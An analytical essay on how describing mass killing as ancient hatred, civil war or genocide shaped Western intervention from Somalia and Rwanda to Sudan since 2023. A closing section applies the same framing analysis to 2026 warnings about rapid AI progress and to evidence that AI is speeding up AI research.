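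People were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan when its chance of success was 95 percent rather than 50 percent, and the effect was the same when almost all of the Braam supported it rather than almost none. Plans that would kill about 2,000 Braam civilians were 24 points less popular than plans that would kill none. In each case, people were choosing between two interventions and could not choose to stay out. When they rated each plan separately, the better chance of success added only about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and Braam support added about half a point.

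Americans care whether an intervention will work, but less than the inequality p × B > C implies. Nearly doubling p, the chance of success, should nearly double the expected benefit, but it raised the ratings only modestly. The researchers did not test chances below 50 percent because they thought worse odds would make an intervention unwise. The ancient-hatreds frame suggests a chance close to zero, where support might fall much more steeply.

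Support among the Braam mattered even when nobody was likely to die, which suggests that people thought the Braam had a right to refuse. The Americans in this experiment cared about the consent of the people under attack, but in May 1994 the United States wanted the consent of both Rwandan parties. Describing the killing as a civil war makes the two kinds of consent easy to confuse, because the parties to a civil war are the government and the rebels, and the victims are not counted separately.

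### Sympathy for the victims

People's willingness to help also depends on who they think is dying. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) reports several experiments on the war in Ukraine. In one with about 1,150 Americans, half read that Russian attacks had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, and the rest read vague remarks about a complicated situation. The first group's support for American help was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, a little less than half the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

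Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the difference between the civil-war frame and the organized-killing frame. About 800 people read that Russia had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainians. One group read that these were civilians, and the other that they were soldiers. Support for American help was 0.22 points higher in the group that read about civilians. The two texts gave different facts, not just different descriptions of the same facts. But a news report can have much the same effect by saying "fighting has killed thousands" when most of the dead are families murdered at home.

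These effects are about as large as the average difference in the Congo study, which Valentino and Weinberg could not distinguish from chance. The studies used different scales and questions, so their numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, the word "genocide" could have a small effect that the Congo study may have missed partly because it had fewer participants.

In a final experiment, 300 people compared invented wars between American allies and adversaries. They were much more likely to support an ally that had lost many civilians, while civilian deaths on the adversary's side made no significant difference. Kraitzman and colleagues conclude that sympathy is selective, but participants could only choose which ally to support and were not asked whether they would protect an adversary's civilians. Bosnia and Rwanda were neither allies nor enemies of the United States, so the experiment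 is weak evidence of how much deaths there would have mattered to participants.

### A test that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to have compared outsiders who read that a war comes from ancient hatred with outsiders who read that leaders are organizing the same killing. Outsiders read the Kosovo stories, but the comparison was between a case for intervention and a case against it. The Syrian study tested a story about an old religious division on its own, but the participants were people who had fled the war.

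A direct test would keep the place, the number of dead and the identity of the victims the same, and change only the explanation. One group would read about a feud going back centuries, another about a war between two guilty sides, and a third about a campaign directed by named leaders. The researchers would ask separately whether outside force could stop the killing, whether the victims deserved help, and whether the reader's own government should act. If the first two answers differed between groups but the third did not, the descriptions would have affected beliefs but not the policy people wanted. Some readers should also see two explanations together, because most newspaper readers did.

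Until someone does this, the claim that talk of ancient hatreds made the public less willing to intervene remains an inference, though a reasonable one, because changing a whole story can change opinion and people prefer interventions that are likely to succeed. The size of the effect is unknown, and the results from Israel show that people can change their minds about whether a conflict is hopeless and still want the same policy.

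### Why the public is a poor guide to officials

Even a perfect experiment on the public would be weak evidence about Christopher or Boutros-Ghali. Survey participants read one short text about a place they know little about and answer within minutes, while officials read cables for months and argue with colleagues who have read them too. Eagleburger had known Yugoslavia for years, and one paragraph about ancient hatreds was unlikely to change his view of it. Officials also have to live with the consequences of their decisions, which survey participants who choose to send troops to Esor do not.

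A deeper problem is that experiments assign descriptions at random, whereas officials choose their own, and the rationalization hypothesis is about that choice. Even if an experiment shows that a description can change people's minds, it doesn't show that the description changed a minister's mind.

Experiments are more useful for testing whether a description works as an excuse. Dill and colleagues cite research showing that public opinion influences American decisions about military intervention. But officials respond to what they expect voters to think, and those expectations can be wrong. In 1993, most of Clinton's advisers doubted that the public would accept a large force for Sarajevo. No survey experiment measures that kind of expectation.

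American officials who avoided the word "genocide" in 1994 may have feared a public outcry. Judging by the Congo study, the word alone would not have caused one, but the fear could still have shaped what they said. They may also have worried about legal duties, which an opinion survey does not measure.

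## Comparing cases to see whether the description mattered

Comparing cases can test whether a description affects what governments do, which survey experiments cannot, because governments change their policies and have faced similar killings under different descriptions. If the ancient-hatreds frame kept Western forces out of Bosnia, it should have lost influence before they intervened. If calling killings "genocide" leads governments to send troops, they should have sent them to Darfur after the word was used there.

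### Why NATO bombed in August 1995

Any ancient hatreds in Bosnia in 1992 would still have been there in August 1995, and three years of killing had worsened the hatreds that did exist. NATO nevertheless began a sustained bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serb army on 30 August.

President Clinton was still talking about old hatreds on 5 June, when he told the CNN interviewer Larry King that the enmities in Bosnia went back 500 years or, some would say, almost a thousand. Daalder (1998) reports in *Decision to Intervene* that Clinton demanded in the same month that his advisers give him a way out of the existing policy.

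Planning for the change began before the Srebrenica massacre, although people often credit the massacre with causing it. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, started to rethink the policy with his staff in May. One Saturday in late June they agreed that the UN force would have to leave, that only the threat of serious force would produce a settlement, and that a settlement could not reverse every Serb gain. Serb forces took Srebrenica in July. The massacre persuaded others, and William Perry, the defense secretary, and General John Shalikashvili, who had succeeded Powell, then led the push for the air campaign that the allies approved in London.

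The administration was also under pressure from its December 1994 commitment to send up to 25,000 American troops to help the UN force withdraw if it had to. The State and Defense Departments wanted to keep the UN force in place, even if that meant no more air strikes. But Lake's staff and Madeleine Albright wanted it to leave, because the allies would oppose bombing as long as the Serbs could take allied soldiers hostage, as they had done with nearly 400 in May. Both groups faced the risk that American soldiers would be sent to Bosnia even if the United States stayed out of the war.

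Lake warned Clinton that the new plan would commit significant force in an election year, and Clinton told him to go ahead. Daalder thinks Clinton agreed mainly because Bosnia was damaging American credibility abroad a little over a year before the election. According to the publisher's description of his book *Getting to Dayton*, Daalder joined the National Security Council staff in 1995, so he may give his former colleagues' planning too much credit.

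According to the UK government's *Bosnia Herzegovina case study*, the war ended when it did because America and Europe settled their differences, Croatian-led advances convinced the Serbs that they were close to defeat, and the UN force had created the conditions for intervention. Daalder, by contrast, treats that force as the main obstacle to intervention. The two accounts mostly agree about the battlefield, where a Croatian and Bosnian offensive cut the Serbs' share of the country from 70 percent to less than half within weeks. But Clinton approved Lake's plan in early August, before most of those gains, so they explain the Serbs' decision to sign better than his decision to act.

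None of these pressures required a new description of the war. The simple model of the decision given earlier, p × B > C, leaves out what a government loses by doing nothing. If that loss is D, a government should act when p × B + D > C. In the earlier example, B was 100 and C was 30, and an official who put the chance of success at 0.2 stayed out because 20 is less than 30. If doing nothing now means a loss of 15, the same official acts without changing his view of Balkan history, because 35 is more than 30.

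The plan kept much of the civil-war frame. It left the Serbs up to 49 percent of Bosnia. If they refused, America would lift the arms embargo, arm the federation of Bosniaks and Croats, and bomb the Serbs while the federation took control of its 51 percent. If the Bosniaks refused, America would lift the embargo and leave them to fight alone. America was threatening both sides to get them to sign, though the threats were far from equal.

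So a president who still spoke of ancient hatreds could go to war once the consequences of doing nothing became serious. The description could matter more in 1993, when doing nothing had few consequences for Western governments and a modest drop in p or B could decide whether they intervened.

### Somalia and Bosnia in 1992

George H. W. Bush kept American soldiers out of Bosnia, but in December 1992, after losing the election, he sent about 21,000 of them to Somalia, where civil war had caused a famine and militias were attacking food convoys. In *Sources of Humanitarian Intervention*, Western (2002) asks why Bush treated the two countries differently. Jon Western had resigned from the State Department over Bosnia, so he knew the debate firsthand and had taken a side in it.

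Western's explanation starts with officials' advantage in information. Early in a distant crisis, they have embassies and intelligence reports, and hardly anyone else knows enough to contradict them. For some months the Bush administration could describe the wars in Bosnia and Somalia as feuds that outsiders could not settle. Then reporters and relief workers sent back their own accounts, and Clinton's campaign used them. In a later book, *Selling Intervention and War*, Western argues that the outcome of such contests depends on who has better information, the media, how united the executive is and how long the crisis lasts. By late 1992, according to Western, the administration worried that Clinton's camp had made it look uncaring, and it judged that Somalia would be easier than Bosnia.

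Western (2005) titles the chapter on the two countries "Famine vs. ancient hatreds and quagmires". Somalia had warring clans too, so officials could have described both countries in terms of ancient hatreds and quagmires. The military had resisted sending American combat troops to Somalia for months, but on 20 November General Barry McCaffrey, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, surprised a meeting of senior officials by calling such an intervention "a doable mission". Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, later explained that "the mission changed". The troops would open the supply routes for food and would not try to disarm anyone. The generals could therefore support the intervention without believing that Somalis hated each other any less, as long as they thought soldiers could protect the routes.

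Western's account does not fit the timing of the final decision well. Bush lost the election on 3 November and approved the operation on 25 November, when looking uncaring could no longer lose him votes. Fear of looking uncaring better explains the food airlift he announced in August, just before his party's convention. By November the small UN force in Somalia was close to collapse. Militias had attacked it at Mogadishu airport on the 12th, and American generals feared they would have to rescue it under fire, so they preferred to go in first with a large force and a limited task. In Bosnia in 1995, a failing UN mission also threatened to draw in American troops on bad terms. Chatterjee offers another explanation for why Somalia and Bosnia were handled differently, based on each president's beliefs and on how much the foreign policy team knew and could learn.

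The argument about information fits Rwanda well. Critics of the official description of Bosnia had three years to displace it. In Rwanda, relief workers and human rights researchers displaced the official description in only about three weeks, but the Security Council had already voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers at the end of the second week.

### Kosovo: an accurate description, and force a year later

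Kosovo was a province of Serbia where about nine in ten people were Albanian. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting a rebel group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, burned villages and drove out the residents. This time American officials quickly described an organized campaign. Albright, by then secretary of state, and the diplomat Richard Holbrooke called for an early response and a credible threat of force to avoid repeating the mistakes of Bosnia. But in December 1998 Daalder still saw no willingness to impose a settlement, and judged the policy little better than muddling through. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999, a year after the crisis began.

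In May 1999, seven weeks into the bombing, Clinton told veterans that he too had sometimes blamed Balkan wars on centuries-old animosities, and added, "I regret it now more than I can say." By then he had bombed Serb forces in two wars, so the retraction cannot have caused either decision to bomb.

Governments can also choose the organized-killing frame because they want to use force. Before the bombing, Western diplomats held peace talks in France, expecting the Albanians to sign and the Serbs to refuse. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, told the BBC a year later that the aim was "to create clarity" about which side was causing the problem. Although Serbian forces were attacking civilians, Rubin's remark describes the mirror image of the rationalization hypothesis, with officials arranging events so that the description would support the policy.

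Kosovo differed from Rwanda in more than how it was described. It lay next to NATO territory, within easy reach of air bases in Italy. There were no lightly armed peacekeepers for the Serbs to take hostage, and NATO's reputation was at stake after Bosnia. In a bachelor's thesis, *Military Intervention, or not?*, Riek (2025) compares the arguments for and against intervention in The New York Times with those in official debate over both countries, and concludes that the media influenced the decisions. Riek uses a model of Robinson's in which coverage can sway only an undecided government. But Riek assumes that governments facing genocide are almost always undecided, which is the point in dispute, and Washington had made up its mind about Rwanda by mid-April 1994.

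### Darfur: an official finding of genocide and no army

In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, attacked government forces, and the government armed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed to attack the communities the rebels came from. In the summer of 2004, interviewers for the US State Department questioned 1,136 refugees in Chad. On 9 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that genocide had been committed in Darfur and might still be going on. He added that the finding required no new action.

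In 1994, American officials worried that calling the killing in Rwanda genocide would oblige them to act. Ten years later, before Secretary of State Colin Powell declared that genocide had occurred in Darfur, the State Department's legal adviser told him that such a finding would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States. The American government paid for relief and supported a small African Union force, but sent no combat troops.

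In January 2005 a UN commission found that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide in Darfur, though its crimes might be no less serious. Two months later the Security Council still took the most forceful legal step of the response, referring Darfur to the International Criminal Court.

In 2004 America was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and trying to complete a peace agreement between Sudan's government and southern rebels, which ended a much longer war. These commitments gave it strong reasons not to intervene in Darfur, and calling the killing genocide did not weaken them. The right word was therefore not enough to bring an army to Darfur. This is weaker evidence about Rwanda in 1994, when peacekeepers were already there and the question was whether to withdraw them.

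### Would troops have reached Rwanda in time?

If no force could have arrived in time to save many people in Rwanda, calling the killing a civil war did little harm even if officials believed it. Alan Kuperman comes close to this conclusion in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001).

Kuperman's argument rests on three estimates. About half of the 500,000 Tutsi victims he counts were dead within roughly two weeks. Clinton could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April. And an American force of about 15,000, with its vehicles and helicopters, would have needed some forty days to arrive, because Rwanda is landlocked and has one main airport. Kuperman calculates that this force would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, a quarter of those who died, and that smaller, faster operations would have saved between 75,000 and 100,000.

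Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch replied in the journal Foreign Affairs that American officials knew much earlier what was happening. She also thought the killing depended on orders from the centre, and that a firm response in the first days would have encouraged the many Hutu officers and officials who were still holding back from the killing. The late start of the killing in Butare gives this some support. In a 1998 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Colonel Scott Feil judged that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers arriving between 7 and 21 April could have changed the outcome.

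An intervention could have used some troops who were already in Rwanda. About a thousand French, Belgian and Italian soldiers were in Kigali within days of the crash to evacuate foreigners, and UNAMIR still had more than 2,000. Kuperman thinks such a force would have been too weak to stop killing across the whole country, and that the killers might have killed faster if they saw a bigger force coming. The worry about faster killing is reasonable, but nobody can check it.

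The date from which Kuperman counts matters most. He chose 20 April partly because early news reports described a civil war and understated the killing. If those reports are why Washington did not know sooner, the misleading description caused some of the delay that he thinks made rescue futile. His argument is therefore a better defence of Clinton than of the description. Even his own figures imply that a late intervention would have saved at least 75,000 people, several times the number that Human Rights Watch says the French operation saved in June.

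### When the story has only villains and victims

Describing violence as organized killing can also mislead. In *Saviors and Survivors* (2009), the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argued that American campaigners had turned Darfur into a moral drama of Arabs exterminating Africans. He traced the violence to drought, to colonial land rules that gave some tribes a homeland and others none, and to a rebellion that the government put down brutally. He argued that campaigners used death tolls that were too high, kept up the alarm after killing had fallen sharply in 2005, and demanded soldiers when Darfur needed a political settlement. Critics answered that Mamdani was far too lenient toward a government whose aircraft and militias had done most of the killing. Both points can be true, because a government can be guilty of most of the deaths in a war that still needs a political settlement.

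There is some evidence that the simple story affected the peace talks. Alex de Waal, who advised the mediators in 2006, recalled that the rebel leader Abdul Wahid al-Nur refused to sign and wanted a guarantee like the one in Bosnia. Kuperman's general theory, drawn from such cases, is that rebels who expect outsiders to rescue the victims of a massacre have a reason to provoke a government that is likely to commit one. A Kosovo Albanian negotiator told the BBC that the KLA understood that more civilian deaths made intervention more likely. Promises of rescue that nobody intends to keep can therefore lead to deaths, though this does not reduce the guilt of those who did the killing.

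In *Dangerous Tales* (2012), Séverine Autesserre examined the stories outsiders told about the war in eastern Congo. Outsiders focused on one cause, the illegal trade in minerals; one kind of victim, raped women and girls; and one remedy, a stronger state. Autesserre credits these stories with attracting attention and money, but they distracted from local disputes over land and power, which caused much of the fighting. A 2010 American law on conflict minerals, together with a temporary mining ban by Congo's government, took away the income of a great many miners who had nothing to do with armed groups. Verpoorten and two colleagues later found that battles and looting increased in gold-mining areas after the law. Efforts to strengthen the state also strengthened the army, which was among the worst abusers. Some armed groups seem to have learned that mass rape would get them noticed.

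A group that was once the victim can also escape scrutiny afterwards. RPF soldiers pursued Hutu refugees into Congo in 1996 and 1997 and massacred very large numbers of them, including women and children, as a UN investigation documented in 2010. The scholar Filip Reyntjens uses the phrase "genocide credit" for the indulgence that Rwanda's new government enjoyed. Carpenter complains in *Cynical Myths* that it became fashionable during Bosnia's war to treat the Serbs as arch villains and the Croats and Muslims as innocents. Most of the evidence on ethnic cleansing counts against Carpenter's wish to call the conflict simply a civil war, but the weak reaction when Croatia drove out the Krajina Serbs gives the complaint some force.

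spiked's *From Somalia to Iraq* (2008), an opinion article, goes further and argues that supporters of intervention set up the "ethnic" description as a straw man. That is hard to accept after Christopher's "problem from hell" and the Security Council's three weeks of ceasefire talk. But the remedy for a false two-sided story is to say who did what, and in what proportion. An account that does this can also record the crimes of the weaker side.

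### Sudan since 2023

Sudan's present war began in April 2023 as a fight for control of the capital, Khartoum, between the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the RSF. Journalists and diplomats often called it a war between two generals, which was accurate enough for the first battles in Khartoum. The description also implied that the generals needed mediators, and America and Saudi Arabia took on that role at talks in Jeddah.

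In West Darfur, far from the capital, the RSF was meanwhile killing civilians of the Masalit, a non-Arab people. Nathaniel Raymond directs a Yale University laboratory that tracks atrocities with satellite images. In *Written Testimony* to a British House of Commons committee, Raymond (2026) states that by July 2023 his team expected the RSF to attack El Fasher, a North Darfur city where survivors of the earlier genocide had taken refuge, and to kill people there for their ethnicity. That month he urged Security Council members to send a UN brigade from neighbouring South Sudan. He said they had about four months before the rains ended and the roads became passable for RSF pickup trucks. He conceded that they probably would not send the brigade.

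Raymond's team briefed British officials more than two dozen times and published nearly 70 reports during the siege of El Fasher, which began in the spring of 2024. Raymond is defending his own warnings, but others gave warnings too. In June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege. In January 2025 the American government formally determined that the RSF and its allies had committed genocide in Sudan. The siege continued until the RSF took the city on 26 and 27 October 2025.

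The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area. They described how the RSF starved the city, surrounded it with more than 31 kilometres of earth walls, and shot people who tried to leave. Fighters asked men whether they were soldiers or civilians and killed them whatever they answered. At the Saudi Hospital they killed more than 460 patients and others. Some women avoided rape by passing as Arab, and captors demanded the highest ransoms for Zaghawa people, the city's largest group. The UN's human rights office counted at least 6,000 dead in the first six days. Raymond's laboratory thinks as many as 60,000 people may have died by the end of November. Nobody may ever know the true number, because the RSF burned and buried bodies for months.

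The mission concluded that the only reasonable explanation was an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and the Fur, another non-Arab people, in whole or in part. In the same report, it classified the fighting as an armed conflict between the army and the RSF. As in Rwanda, the same soldiers were both fighting a civil war and committing genocide. The RSF's language also resembled that of the radio station RTLM. RSF fighters accused civilians of belonging to the forces that defended the city, and RSF leaders announced that they had liberated the city from a "terrorist Islamic army".

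A second report in July 2026 strengthened the finding. FBC News' *UN probe says mass killings, rapes, abductions, starvation by Sudan force amount* (2026), a Reuters story, says it established an intentional policy amounting to genocide. The RSF says its enemies have manufactured such accounts. Arab News' *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan's El-Obeid after finding 'hallmarks of genocide'* (2026) named the RSF in its headline but then wrote of atrocities "committed by the warring parties", which would lead a reader to think that both armies had committed genocide.

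The army has committed crimes as well. AllAfrica's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's* (2026) reports the mission's finding that both forces seriously violated the laws of war in their drone attacks. AllAfrica's *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo* (2026) reports that Sudan's government objects to treating the two sides as equivalent. The government is right about El Fasher, but it also has an obvious interest in drawing attention away from its own drones. On 24 October 2025, its soldiers in El Fasher received orders to withdraw, leaving the civilians to local allies.

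In *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the atrocities "wholly predictable" and asked the Security Council for a mission to protect civilians and an arms embargo on the whole country. In July Amnesty International called for both a ceasefire and a protection force (allAfrica, *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'*, 2026). That combination makes sense where a war and a campaign against civilians are both under way. In September the embargo still covered only Darfur, though by then the RSF was threatening El Obeid, a city of about half a million people.

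Ignorance explains very little of this. Governments had an accurate forecast more than two years before El Fasher fell, and the United States had used the word "genocide" nine months before. Other motives are easy to find. For example, Human Rights Watch wants countries to speak out against the United Arab Emirates' military support for the RSF, but the UAE, which denies giving any, is a valued partner of both Britain and the United States. The phrase "war between two generals" may have helped to keep voters quiet, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

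### What so few cases can settle

| Case | How officials mainly described it | What else influenced them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, late 1992 | Famine made worse by militias | A failing UN force; the task looked easy | About 21,000 American troops |
| Bosnia, 1993 | Old hatred, guilt on all sides | Allied soldiers exposed; inaction cost little | Embargo, relief, neutral peacekeepers |
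| Rwanda, April 1994 | Civil war | American deaths in Somalia; Belgium's withdrawal | Most peacekeepers withdrawn |
| Rwanda, May to July 1994 | Genocide, or "acts of genocide" | No equipment; the RPF was winning | 5,500 troops approved, about 550 present |
| Bosnia, August 1995 | Serb aggression and old hatred together | A failing UN force; credibility; an election | Bombing and a negotiated partition |
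| Kosovo, 1999 | Organized killing and expulsion | NATO's reputation; air bases nearby | 78 days of bombing |
| Darfur, 2004 | Genocide | Iraq; peace talks in southern Sudan | Relief, a small African force, a court referral |
| Sudan, 2025 | Genocide inside a civil war | Ties with the Emirates | No protection force |

Officials called the killing genocide in Rwanda from May, in Darfur and in Sudan, and few or no soldiers came. American troops went to Somalia without any finding of organized killing. So calling killing genocide is neither sufficient nor necessary for intervention, though the description could still affect how likely intervention is.

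Measuring such an effect requires cases that differ only in how the killing was described, and the table has none. The closest pair is Bosnia in 1993 and Bosnia in 1995, but at least four other things changed between those years. Even if description, cost and national interest each had only two values, they would make eight combinations. The table's eight cases could cover each combination only once, and they leave some with no case at all. Soderlund and a colleague studied ten crises of the 1990s to find out what determined intervention, which is a larger sample but still a small one.

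The cases are not independent either. Officials stayed out of Rwanda partly because of Somalia, and bombed Serbia over Kosovo partly because of Bosnia. The cases are also famous because so many people died. If a government ever described an organized campaign correctly, threatened its leaders and stopped it early, few people would have died and few scholars would have written about it. Leaving out any such successes makes accurate descriptions look less useful than they may be.

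The order of events within each case is therefore better evidence than the number of cases on each side. In Bosnia in 1995, policy changed without a new description, and in Sudan it failed to change after one. Both are strong evidence against the description as the main cause. The description had its best chance of making a difference in Rwanda in the second week of April 1994, when foreign troops were already in Kigali, most of the people who would be killed were still alive, and several members of the Security Council had little information beyond what the Secretariat told them.

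## Warnings of rapid AI progress described as hype or ordinary competition

In September 2026 several people who build AI warned that it was improving faster than anyone was learning to control it. Some writers said the warnings were advertising. Others, including the American president, came to treat the rapid progress as a contest their side had to win. Both responses can make waiting look prudent, as talk of ancient hatreds and civil war did in the 1990s. This comparison is an inference, and none of the warners or critics named below appears to have made it.

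### One week in September

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Two days later Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

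Within hours Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Coxon, who had trained models there and earlier at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. It would be self-improving if it did the research to build its own successors, which could make each generation arrive sooner than the last.

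Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, told the BBC that 10 percent was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

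Coxon's post had more than 160 million views by 12 September, according to *“AI毁灭人类”警报拉响，OpenAI、Anthropic前研究员离职发声* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026).

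Many news organisations reported the warning largely as it was given. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* is typical. *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The National, placed Coxon's warning in a series of "increasingly dire warnings" from inside the industry. So the warnings got far more attention in their first week than Rwanda did in April 1994.

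Some doubters criticized Coxon instead of the argument. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, stressed that Coxon had reportedly spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the extinction prediction but defended Coxon, who had worked at the two companies for about three years in total.

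### The case that the warnings sell the product

OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who pay such prices must believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Employers who hear that AI could kill everyone may conclude that it can also handle routine tasks such as answering email. Serazio points out that leading figures in AI called for a pause in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

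Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI impress investors and draw attention away from the environmental damage AI companies do. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it.

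The critics' case doesn't depend on anyone lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and explains how sincere fear can serve ambition. People who think AI is very dangerous tell themselves that if they don't build it carefully, someone worse will build it carelessly, so they treat the danger as a reason to build it. Seymour traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Marcus also believes the insiders are sincere, but thinks a decade of such talk has mostly made their companies richer and more powerful.

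In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that reporters chose their experts by assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball argues that someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a species dies out. Marcus adds that he has never seen anyone explain well how machines would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone.

These are good reasons to look for other evidence, and Marcus's objection is serious whoever is making money. But people who call a warning hype may mean that it is exaggerated, or only that it helps sales. Serazio claims only that it helps sales, and says the risks can also be real. Samrat X and Sharma likewise think that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool people about the technology, and that it may still kill everyone. The fact that a warning helps sales is not a reason for inaction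 unless the warning is also exaggerated.

It is also unclear how well the warnings work as advertising. Marcus writes that every cry of doom brings billions more from investors, but investors also saw sales growing very fast and would probably have invested without the warnings. A company that tells the public its product could kill them also invites regulation.

The table sets out the hype frame and the competition frame beside the account that the warners give.

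| | Hype frame | Competition frame | The warners' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Companies exaggerate AI's power while its present harms go unnoticed | A rival may get the most powerful AI first | AI is improving faster than anyone is learning to control it |
| Cause | The need for investment, sales and attention | Ordinary rivalry between companies or countries | Companies race, and AI speeds up its own development |
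| Moral judgment | The warners are selling something, knowingly or not | Everyone is racing, so no racer is especially to blame | The developers are gambling with other people's lives |
| Remedy | Discount the warnings and deal with present harms | Go faster, or at least never slow down alone | Slow down together until control catches up |

### Whether the sellers exaggerated

If AI companies had been exaggerating, AI should have turned out weaker than they predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened.

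| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
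| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic: Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Critics had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype, so he has some interest in this result, but he also counted his own errors. In his two clear misses, he had predicted far slower progress than occurred. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

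AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, and the four failures include predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Musk and Altman. But five is a very small sample, and the site marks a forecast as missed once the deadline passes, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Amodei, for example, had said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by 2025, and by October 2026 it was writing most of Google's. In both records, company leaders give dates that are too early. A reader who added a year to every date would still have expected very fast progress.

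Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. One would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI resembles earlier general technologies, whose effects came slowly because people and institutions took a long time to adopt them. They insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their argument is a better reason for calm than describing the warnings as hype, because it can be right even if every claim about what AI can do is accurate.

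### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a 28 October article for a group that campaigns against the harms of AI, said there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Eight days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published such evidence. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models.

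METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. When it included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one.

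Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the growth rate of AI capability. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, M, so the growth rates of C and M add up. If better methods normally supply half of the growth and C keeps growing at its old rate, M has to grow three times as fast to double the total. If better methods supply two-thirds, M has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think, so Cotra assumes that speeding up M by some factor takes roughly the square of that factor in labour. Speeding it up by a factor of two to three therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on about ten because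 each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally guess twelve, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

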